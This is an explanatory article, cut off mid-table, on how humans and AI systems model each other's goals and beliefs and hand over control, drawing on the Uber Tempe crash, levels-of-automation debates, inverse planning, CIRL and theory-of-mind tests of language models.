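# Theory of mind and control handover in human-AI teams

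## Human-AI teams, theory of mind and the transfer of control

When a person and an AI system work on the same task, each needs some idea of what the other wants, knows and is about to do, and control has to pass between them at the right moments. Engineers first met this problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and then in automated cars. It now also arises with software agents that write code or sort office messages. Research on it comes from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics, multi-agent computing, and the psychology of how people understand one another. Mutual understanding and the transfer of control are hard to study separately because a transfer that looks sound to one side can fail if the other is missing information.

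On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with a single human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it discarded the record of her earlier positions with each change, and did not place her even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it registered an emergency that the braking Uber allowed could not avert. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the software to withhold braking for one second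 in such emergencies and to rely on the operator to step in. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and was looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

NTSB emphasises the operator's distraction, which it regards as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Uber's poor oversight. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed how the remaining one behaved. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The crash was also a failed handover, though NTSB does not call it that. Uber's design relied on the operator to watch the road, which she was not doing. Her behaviour suggests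 that she was relying on the car to handle whatever lay ahead, but its software had spent four seconds failing to predict where a pedestrian was going.

### The terms

In psychology, theory of mind is the capacity to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to another party and use them to predict its behaviour. The operator in Tempe used a loose form of it whenever she guessed what the car would do. A car that estimated from her gaze whether she had seen the pedestrian would also be using it, even if the car had no mind.

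A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system whose actions depend on each other as they work on a shared task. Control is the authority to make a given decision or carry out a given action at a given moment, so different members of the team can control different actions at the same time. In Tempe, the software still controlled the steering during the second in which emergency braking was up to the operator. A handover is a transfer of control between a person and an AI system, in either direction. A takeover is a handover in which the person takes control from the AI, whether asked to or not.

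Handovers to the machine are less familiar, but some US fighter aircraft have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the flight controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research by a committee of the US National Academies, credits the system with saving several lives but cautions that it may also make pilots complacent.

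### What joint activity requires

Much of the field's vocabulary for working together comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation, which *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended to teamwork in general. A joint activity is an extended set of actions by parties who intend to work together and whose work is interdependent. These two criteria exclude much of what people call teamwork. Musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves have worked in parallel, because neither's work affected the other's.

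The criterion of intention is hard to apply when one party is a machine. Klein and colleagues report that the computer scientist William Clancey would call software agents "assistants" and avoid describing their work as "teamwork" or "collaboration", because he holds that true collaboration requires a being with projects of its own. Klein and colleagues accept that people and machines do not work together as people do, but they keep the words because they may help designers build automation that surprises its users less. This practical defence seems sufficient. One can speak of a human-AI team without settling whether the AI intends anything, as long as its actions and the person's depend on each other.

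In 2004, the same four researchers and Robert Hoffman set out four requirements for carrying out a joint activity: a Basic Compact, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground.

The Basic Compact is an often tacit agreement to support coordination. It commits each party to give up some short-term goals for the joint work, to help repair misunderstandings, and to signal before dropping out. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a two-car convoy, an example from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Alice knows the way home from a party and lets Bob, who does not, follow her. If they have never confirmed the arrangement, a small misunderstanding can end it. Bob sees Alice turn down one side street after another, concludes that she is lost and drives off on his own, while she circles back to look for him. If they had agreed directly, each would have been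 obliged to signal before leaving. The parties also have to keep renewing the compact as they work.

Mutual predictability matters because team members cannot plan their own part without a fair idea of what the others will do and how long they will take. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in which automation behaved unpredictably. Pilots had entered a landing approach and several altitude limits, and air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. When they typed in the new runway, the automation accepted it but deleted the altitude limits without warning, although the limits still applied. A human co-pilot would have kept them in mind. Only two of the 18 experienced pilots recovered in time. Four never noticed or understood what had happened, and the other 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

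Directability is each party's ability to deliberately change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities shift. For software agents, Klein and colleagues favour policies, which are explicit limits on behaviour that people can change while the agent runs. Something outside the agent enforces these limits, so a faulty agent cannot exempt itself.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and use to interpret each other. It lets a relay runner shout "stick" and have the next runner put a hand back for the baton. Common ground decays, so the parties have to keep checking, updating and repairing it for as long as they work together, a process called grounding.

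These requirements can conflict. An agent that adapts to its partner's habits becomes harder for that partner to predict, and people may then hesitate to adapt in return. In 2004 the researchers judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that people could hope at best for a teammate comparable to a young child. Language-model agents can now say in plain words that they are stuck or about to stop, which partly answers that objection, but this ability doesn't guarantee that they will do so when it matters.

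Predictability remains a difficulty. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) examines an AI agent in workplace teams, where people found it hard to judge how far to trust the agent because they had no clear picture of how it operated. They found it useful when it worked, for example when it recovered a document buried in a long chat thread. Yet some moved sensitive matters such as hiring decisions into private chats without the agent. These are participants' own accounts, but if they are typical, the agent also lacks a full picture of its teammates, since it cannot share common ground about conversations that exclude it.

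From the four requirements the researchers derived ten challenges for anyone who wants to make automation a "team player". An agent must be able to:

1. enter into a Basic Compact;
2. form adequate models of the other parties' intentions and actions;
3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. take direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret its partners' signals about theirs;
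7. negotiate goals;
8. plan collaboratively, treating every plan as provisional;
9. help to manage the team's attention;
10. help to keep down the cost of coordination.

Only some of these mention control, but several determine whether a handover works. An adequate model of the partner includes whether they are in trouble, which is often the reason to hand over control. Goal negotiation matters because a party that takes over a task halfway may be pursuing a different goal from the party that began it.

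Managing attention depends partly on timing, and automation has often warned people too late. A signal at the wrong moment can also do harm. Klein and colleagues cite aviation accidents in which controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist and the pilots then skipped critical steps. Whoever offers control therefore has to judge whether the recipient can be interrupted.

Teams have to limit how much they signal, monitor and confirm, because each takes time and effort. A team that confirmed every small transfer would get little else done. Uber's one-second delay before braking was a saving of a kind, since it spared the car abrupt manoeuvres over hazards that did not exist, but it left the operator to discover the real hazard by herself.

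### Levels of automation and the dispute over them

Researchers usually describe who has control with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT working on undersea robots, proposed in 1978. In the later wording by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 5 upwards it can also act. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts on its own and then tells the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 it does so only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

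Uber's car would rate near the top of this scale for steering and ordinary braking. For emergency braking, it dropped to something like level 1 for one second. The scale captures that drop well enough, but it does not capture that the operator was unaware of it.

That gap is close to the centre of the critics' case. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, call levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because the levels leave out how team members depend on one another. Other critics listed by the National Academies object that the scales lack a scientific basis, fix the division of labour in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. In practice, moving part of a person's work to a machine changes the rest of the person's job, although a scale of this sort suggests that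 it stays the same. The Tempe operator's job was to watch a machine drive, which is duller than driving and in some ways harder.

The critics would start from the dependence between the parties. Several of them worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a Florida research institute whose slides define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships through which parties manage the dependencies in a joint activity (IHMC, 2017). These dependencies include those the task requires and those that merely offer an opportunity to help. On that view, the designer asks what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other for each function, then divides the labour according to the answers.

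Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who ran many of the experiments on levels of automation, replied separately in 2018. As the National Academies summarise their case, the scales define the vague word "semi-autonomous" by specifying how the parties can share control of each function. They also let researchers measure systematically how automation affects people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation. The levels can, and often do, change from moment to moment. Designers have to decide how control is shared whether or not they use a scale.

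The committee considers the critics refuted. That seems too generous, and its summary of the experimental findings comes from a review by Endsley herself. The experiments do show that the scales are useful. For example, people at intermediate levels followed a situation better than people who oversaw a fully automated system, though generally not well enough to avoid being out of the loop, meaning that they no longer followed the task closely enough to resume it at once. In one study, Kaber and Endsley found that the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness of the situation, while the time they spent under automated rather than manual control mainly affected their workload. Nobody could have separated those effects without some way of grading the automation. But these findings don't address the complaint about interdependence. A level specifies where control of a function lies,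 but not what the parties need to know about each other for control to move, and that knowledge matters more often when the levels change more freely.

Either the system or the person can decide when the level of automation changes. The National Academies call the first arrangement adaptive automation and the second adaptable automation. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that studies comparing the two generally favour leaving the choice with the person, on workload, performance and preference, though she judged the research base limited. People who choose for themselves can see the change coming and prepare for it, but they may be too busy to make it when it would help most.

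### Why a handover needs theory of mind

A party that gives up control has to judge whether the other is able and willing to take it, and informed enough to use it. Klein and colleagues give a largely similar list of what partners most need to know about each other: roles, the routines the team can carry out, each member's skills, goals and commitment to the joint work, and what they call stance, which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities.

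In Tempe, two of the three conditions held, at least on paper. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licensing, experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and intoxication as factors, so she was able to take over. Taking over was also her job, and Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. But she lacked information about the road in the previous five seconds. Uber could establish ability and willingness when it hired and trained her, but whether she was informed changed from one glance to the next, and could only have been tracked by monitoring her attention during the drive. Uber added real-time monitoring of operators' attentiveness after the crash.

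The receiving party also needs a model, if only to know that it now has control. The crew of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013, believed that the aircraft was still controlling its airspeed after that task had passed to them. In *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, NTSB found that the pilot flying had a "faulty mental model" of the automation and unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The autothrottle had gone into HOLD, a mode that leaves the thrust levers where they are. NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change, and the levers were still at idle at 500 feet.

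Some handovers require very little theory of mind. The fighter's ground-collision system can use a crude rule because an aircraft seconds from the ground is evidence enough that the pilot will not pull up in time, and because the system taking control has been tracking the terrain all along. Passing control to a person who has been doing something else is more like the relay race that Klein and colleagues describe. The waiting runner watches how tired the incoming runner looks, starts more slowly if the other is flagging, and is already moving when the baton arrives. A coach who tried to call the moment from the side of the track would only confuse them. Uber's engineers likewise set the timing of their handover from outside, months in advance, when they wrote the one-second pause into the design.

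## How an AI infers a person's goals and beliefs

An AI that chose the timing of a handover, instead of following a preset rule, would need to keep estimating what its partner wanted and what the partner believed about the situation. It could observe neither directly, so it would have to infer them from the partner's actions. The best-developed method for this is inverse planning, which infers the goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains this as the reverse of ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and produces a plan.

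### Inverse planning step by step

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed the method as an account of how people understand one another, but an AI can run the same calculation. It begins with a set of candidate goals, g, and a set of candidate beliefs, b. It gives each a prior probability, P(g) or P(b), which reflects how likely it seemed before the person did anything. The AI also needs a model of behaviour, P(a | g, b), which is the probability that someone with goal g and belief b would take action a. When it observes an action, it combines these terms using Bayes' rule:

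P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) P(b) P(g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The AI multiplies the three terms on the right for each pair of goal and belief, then scales the results so they add up to one. Probability rises for the pairs that made the action likely and falls for the others.

Most of the psychology is in the model of behaviour. It usually assumes that people are roughly rational, meaning that they tend to choose the actions that serve their goals at least cost, given what they believe. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common version:

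P(a | g, b) = exp(−β C(a)) / Σ exp(−β C(a′))

Here C(a) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with action a, in the world as the person believes it to be. The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. β sets how consistently the person picks the action with the lowest C(a). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high values the person almost never chooses a worse action.

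Suppose an AI has swapped the contents of two kitchen cupboards, so that the cups are now on the left and the plates on the right. A person comes in and walks left. The AI assumes the person is equally likely to want a cup or a plate. It also assumes that, 90% of the time, people walk to the side where they believe the item is, which corresponds to a β of about 2.2 if going to the wrong side takes one extra unit of effort.

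If the AI takes it for granted that the person knows about the swap, it infers "cup" with a probability of 0.90 and has no reason to speak. A more careful AI gives a probability of 0.8 to the person not knowing, perhaps because they were out of the room at the time. It then has four combinations to weigh:

| Goal | Knows of the swap? | Prior | Chance of walking left | Product | Probability after the walk |
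|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Plate | Yes | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cup | No | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Plate | No | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The two rows for a plate add up to 0.74. Since the plates are now on the right, the person is probably heading for the wrong cupboard, and the AI should speak up. Both AIs saw the same movement and used the same model of how people act, but they reached opposite conclusions because the less careful one assumed the person knew what it knew.

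Most tasks involve several actions, so the AI multiplies the probabilities of the successive actions. It also has to update its estimate of what the person believes, because people notice new things as they move. To do this, researchers usually model the person as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of someone who acts in stages while seeing only part of the situation.

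If the careful AI stayed silent, the person might open the left cupboard, find cups and turn to the right one. By the same 90% rule, the probability of "plate" would then rise from 0.74 to about 0.96. But the person would already have discovered the swap, so the AI's greater confidence would be little use. To help, an AI has to act while it is still fairly unsure.

### Tests against human judgement

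The main evidence for inverse planning comes from experiments on how people interpret simple animations. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 16 participants animations of a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. In one scene, the student can see the Korean truck from his office but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected the Mexican truck to be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

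Participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. The inverse-planning model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, as the less careful AI did in the kitchen, the correlation fell to about zero for beliefs and 0.72 for desires. A wrong assumption about beliefs therefore also makes inferences about goals less accurate. Removing the assumption that walking takes effort weakened the predictions similarly.

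A competing model without mental states linked features of the student's movement directly to participants' ratings. It predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, but it needed ten weights fitted to the data and did worst of all the models on desires, at 0.62. In a second experiment, participants could not see where the food carts were and had to work out their positions from the path of someone who could. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the model based on movement. Inferring unseen facts from a person's actions could be valuable in a human-AI team, because a driver who brakes for no apparent reason may have seen something that the car's sensors missed.

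These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with onlookers. They cannot show that either would be right about a real person, because the student was a triangle on a grid and had no actual beliefs to check. The researchers also excluded five of their 78 original scenes because the behaviour in them did not fit the assumption of a rational agent, but an AI working with a person cannot discard its partner's odd behaviour.

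### Goal recognition and belief-desire-intention models

Computer scientists had long worked on the same problem under the names of plan recognition and goal recognition. Classic systems, including one that Henry Kautz and James Allen described in 1986, represented tasks as hierarchies of goals and steps, and used logic to determine which goals the observed steps could serve. In a restaurant example from Baker and colleagues, a cook who fetches two raw eggs may be helping with a frittata or a soufflé. Logic can rule out dishes that need no eggs, but it can't determine which of these two is more likely.

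Later systems added probabilities, but someone had to specify how likely each action was under each plan, or collect enough recorded behaviour to estimate it. Inverse planning derives these probabilities from the assumption that people act rationally, so it can cope with situations that nobody has recorded. Goal recognition's main contribution is a detailed breakdown of a task into steps, which lets an AI judge both what a cook is making and how far through the recipe they are.

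The two traditions have since moved closer together. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the multi-agent research community, describes recognition systems that use existing planners to evaluate each candidate goal. It also describes goal mirroring, in which an agent uses its own planning abilities to generate hypotheses about someone else's behaviour. Mirroring removes the need to build a separate planner for the partner, but its accuracy depends on how closely the agent resembles the partner. For example, a robot that never tires will overestimate how far a person is willing to walk if it assumes the person plans as it does.

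Belief-desire-intention (BDI) models represent an agent's intentions, the plans it has committed to carrying out, separately from its beliefs and desires. Intentions usually survive interruptions. A person who has decided to lay the table for six and stops to answer the phone will probably come back to set out the remaining plates. An AI that tracked only beliefs and desires might have to infer the goal again from what the person did after the call.

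Developers can use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) model both for an agent's own reasoning and for its hypotheses about a partner, which helps keep the two separate. Such a model would have given the less careful AI in the kitchen one entry for where the cups were and another for where the person thought they were. But the model mainly organises information, and the AI still needs goal recognition or inverse planning to fill in the entries about the partner.

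### When the partner is also modelling the AI

So far the person in the kitchen has taken no notice of the AI. In practice, the person may know that the AI moves things around and expect it to object if they head for the wrong cupboard. They would then take its silence as confirmation that they have chosen the right one. To anticipate this, the AI has to model what the person believes about the AI and expects it to do.

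*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) sets out interactive POMDPs, in which an agent holds probabilities over the state of the world and over models of the other agent, which may in turn include models of the original agent. The framework arranges these models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, so it can represent the thought "they think that I think the cups are on the left". The observer in the food-truck model is at level 1, since the student it watches is not thinking about being watched.

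Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit with a game in which opening one door gains a player 10 points and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. A player can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. It makes sense for a lone player to listen until fairly sure where the tiger is and then open a door. With two players, the tiger's position is randomized again whenever either of them opens a door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each player also hears a creak, with 90% accuracy, when the other opens a door.

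A player who models the other can estimate when they would have heard enough to open a door, and so which earlier growls still count. If the player treats the other as noise instead, they have to discount all earlier growls a little, in case the other has since opened a door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that solutions that model the other player are at least as good as those that treat them as noise, and usually better. Their framework doesn't require the two parties to share a goal, so it suits teams whose members' aims only partly overlap.

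### When only the person knows the goal

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person also has a reason to help the AI understand. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which is closely related to inverse planning, uses a person's behaviour to infer their reward function, a numerical description of how much they value each outcome. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to make a robot helpful. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should aim to maximise the person's reward. Second, the method assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were learning, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way of teaching someone else to make it. A good teacher might explain the steps and point out where the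 spare coffee is.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models a human and a robot as players in a game. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both therefore benefit if the robot learns it, and useful teaching can emerge without anyone programming it in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. The person's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, so that each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot can't tell from two staples whether the preference is slight or strong, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot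 makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The researchers also tested the idea in simulation, using a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward settings. A simulated human who chose movements to inform the robot taught it significantly better than one who simply performed the task as well as possible. The teacher was an algorithm, but work with people offers some support. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that learning algorithms benefited from demonstrations by people who were trying to show the task as well as do it.

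People may find it difficult to teach a robot. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that to teach optimally, a person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so it may be easier just to do the task well. Calculating the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot also assumes that someone can program both to follow them, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible for a human.

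Later work removed some of these restrictions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method for solving the game, which also works when the human is not perfectly rational. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated humans still taught the robots through their actions, and the robots interpreted those actions as teaching. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a person and a learner who act at the same time, which is closer to teamwork than a lesson followed by a test.

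### Why partner modelling is still hard

Many combinations of goal and belief fit the same action. The usual way to narrow them down is to assume that the person acts rationally, which *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) describes as the premise that makes inference possible despite an infinite number of explanations. Prior probabilities and further observations narrow them further. In the kitchen example, the AI's inference about the goal depended heavily on its prior for whether the person knew about the swap. If the AI had given a probability of 0.5 to the person not knowing, it could not have learned anything about the goal from the walk to the left. The walk couldn't correct the prior either. The AI put the chance that the person didn't know at 0.8 before the walk, and the two table entries for not knowing still add up to 0.8 afterwards (0.08 + 0.72).

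The AI's list of goals may also leave out the right one. If the person is going left to open a window, the probabilities of "cup" and "plate" will still add up to one, so the result won't reveal the mistake. *AutoToM* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a system that automatically proposes and adjusts a model of the person's mental states, so nobody has to specify one by hand for each situation. Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting a language model propose interpretations while a separate, explicit record tracks the evidence and uncertainty for each. They acknowledge that something still has to validate the proposals. Asking the person is often simpler, though it takes their time and attention.

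People are also not consistently rational. The standard remedy is a parameter, β, that allows for a certain rate of error, but it is hard to set well. In the CIRL simulations, a robot that expected almost random behaviour learned nothing from what it saw. A robot that expected near-perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect path and the human had no way to signal which preference applied. Intermediate settings of β worked best.

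Even a well-chosen β accounts only for unsystematic errors, not for systematic ones such as habits. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges this limit in its own model. Suppose the person in the kitchen always tries the left cupboard first, whatever they want. Their walk then gives no evidence about the goal, and the right answer is 0.5 for each, but the careful AI would still report 0.74 for "plate". *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) models the mistakes themselves, which is more demanding. This can explain more behaviour, but it also means that more explanations fit any one action. For example, someone who walks the wrong way may have a false belief, a habit or a poor plan.

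The computation needed for agents to reason about each other's reasoning grows quickly with each level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent considering M models of its partner at each level has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs to reason at level l. With ten models per level, level 3 requires about a thousand, and even one POMDP can be hard to solve. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that inference and planning also depend on each other, because an agent has to simulate its partner's planning to infer what the partner is thinking, and simulate the partner's inferences to plan its own actions.

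Researchers reduce the computation by limiting the number of levels and approximating the rest. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples of the possibilities, while the 2023 work trains neural networks to make the inferences quickly. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation to polynomial time, but it predicts the partner's intentions as if the partner could observe the whole situation. This is reasonable for agents with good sensors but would fail in the kitchen example, where the inference depends on what the person has not seen.

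An agent limited to any fixed number of levels of reasoning can also make errors when its partner reasons one level deeper. Game theorists often avoid levels and look for an equilibrium, a set of mutually consistent actions and beliefs. But *The Paradox of Social Interaction* notes that such models typically allow many solutions and need another mechanism to choose among them. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can both step to their left or both step to their right, and either solution is consistent.

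Most human-AI teams probably don't need deeply nested reasoning about beliefs. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning about what others think one thinks helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones. Gurney also points to ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. The coaches made useful contributions but had little need for theory of mind, because the teams could do well without much social interaction. Gurney proposes that an AI should model other minds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the parties have different information. The proposal is theoretical and concerns conflict, but that condition suits cooperation too. For example, if the person had watched the AI swap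 the cupboards, the simpler calculation would have been enough.

People also change their goals partway through a task. Baker and colleagues (2009) give the example of a woman who is walking down the street, pauses, then turns and runs the other way. A model that allows only one fixed goal can explain this only as unusually erratic walking. They built one model in which goals can change after any action, and another in which a person can have a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. They compared the models with the judgements of 16 people who watched moving dots in mazes, and the model with changing goals fitted best. In one maze, the dot went around a wall although a gap offered a shorter route to goal B, so participants thought B was unlikely. They quickly changed their minds when the dot turned towards B, and the model explains this as an inference that the dot's goal had changed.

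The remedy depends on a parameter for how often goals change. If an AI sets it too low, it will keep inferring a goal that the person has abandoned. If it sets it too high, it will rely only on the latest step and mistake a detour for a change of goal. The right value probably differs between people and tasks. Many models avoid the issue by holding the goal fixed. The food-truck model keeps desires constant within each scene, and CIRL assumes that the reward never changes. Mirsky and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI calendar assistants, which have to distinguish a lasting preference from a constraint that applies only this week.

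Small signals such as pauses are even harder to interpret because their meaning depends on the situation. In the food-truck experiment, the student pauses for one frame when the far parking spot comes into view. If a truck is there, both participants and the model treat the pause as weak evidence that this truck may not be the one he wanted. If the spot is empty, the pause gives no evidence about which of the missing trucks he was hoping for. An inverse-planning model can make that distinction because it represents what the student has just seen. But the researchers had built a pause at that moment into the model. Real people also pause because they are tired or have heard a noise, and an AI can attribute a pause only to causes that its model includes.

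Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied automation in aircraft cockpits, have argued that people and machines inherently differ in how well they coordinate, and that this difference will always make human-agent teams hard to design. People read each other's pauses, pace and posture without effort, but in 2004 few agents were designed to do so. Researchers were then trying to narrow the gap by making fuller use of the channels through which an agent can communicate with a person, and by inferring the person's mental state from physiological measurements in real time. Such measurements are limited because a camera, for example, can show that a driver's eyes are on the road but not that the driver has noticed a pedestrian.

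Since then, language models have greatly improved machines' ability to interpret what people say, although Mirsky and colleagues caution that the models' results on theory-of-mind tasks still vary with how the task is set up. "Always" therefore seems too strong. The asymmetry seems to be a set of separate gaps, some closing faster than others, rather than a fixed property of machines. Machines have improved far more at interpreting words than at interpreting silence, and people often say nothing when they are about to need help or lose track of a task.

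## How well language models read their human partners

Language models interpret what people say far better than earlier software did, but a teammate also has to act usefully on that interpretation. A model can correctly answer a question about what someone believes and still do the wrong thing next. Psychological tests mostly measure how well models answer such questions, so researchers who want to measure how models act have to put language-model agents to work with people, or with software that stands in for them.

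### Answering questions about beliefs

The best-known psychological test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. A child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and that Anne then moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. A child who answers "the box" makes the same mistake as the less careful AI in the kitchen example, which acted as if the person had the same information it had.

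By 2023, some language models could pass written false-belief tests. That year Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 struggled when he made trivial changes to the stories, such as rewording them or adding irrelevant details. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, take this as a sign that the models depended on surface patterns. But they also cite work by James Strachan and colleagues, who found that people fail altered tests too, possibly because they hold on to their first understanding of a story. Failing an altered test is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot reason about beliefs. Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was better than people at understanding irony and hints but worse at recognising a faux pas.

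A more revealing weakness is that language models can identify what someone believes yet fail to predict what they will do. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, cite results from SimpleToM, a 2024 set of test questions. GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time on what a character knew or believed, about 50% on what the character would do, and about 15% on whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. In the kitchen, these questions would be whether the person knows about the swapped cupboards, which cupboard they will open, and whether opening it was reasonable. An AI that got only the first question right could identify the person's mistaken belief but would be no better at stepping in before they reached the wrong cupboard.

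Developers have long since replaced these models, and newer ones may well score higher, but the tests would still have other limits. Yin and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that 75.5% of theory-of-mind measures cover only beliefs, not desires, intentions or emotions. The review also criticises the tests for always making the model an outside observer of a fixed story. In teamwork, the partner reacts to what the model does. *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, reports that the Oxford professor Geoff Bird called on the field to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The workshop also held a hackathon on problems beyond the Sally-Anne story.

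In the same volume, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel discuss SAMI, an agent that introduces students on a Georgia Tech online master's course to others with similar interests. SAMI has served more than 11,000 users, who have often asked for corrections to what it stored about them. For instance, it may read "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul" and record Seoul as the student's current location. Avoiding that mistake requires no subtle reasoning about beliefs, but the mistake is enough to send a student the wrong introductions.

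### Completing an unclear instruction

Saad and colleagues designed a test in which an agent has to act on an incomplete instruction. It takes place on a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person, the principal, wants one gem but does not name it. The principal walks part of the way and then asks for help. The agent has to work out which gem the principal wants and fetch whatever the principal needs to reach it.

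In one scenario, the principal walks up to a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" A gem lies beyond the red door, but a yellow door also blocks the way to it. An agent that takes the request literally brings only the red key, which leaves the principal stuck at the yellow door. To know to bring both keys, as a good assistant would, the agent has to infer the goal from the principal's movement, as in inverse planning, and then notice that the red key alone isn't enough to reach it.

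Eight of the 20 scenarios had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. Three language models took the agent's role under two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt explained the task and walked through two problems. The fuller prompt gave seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, plus extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wanted. For comparison, 52 students with science and engineering backgrounds took the agent's role in ten scenarios each, with nearly the same information as in the basic prompt.

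| | Goal correct, basic prompt | Goal correct, worked examples | Whole plan correct, basic prompt | Whole plan correct, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
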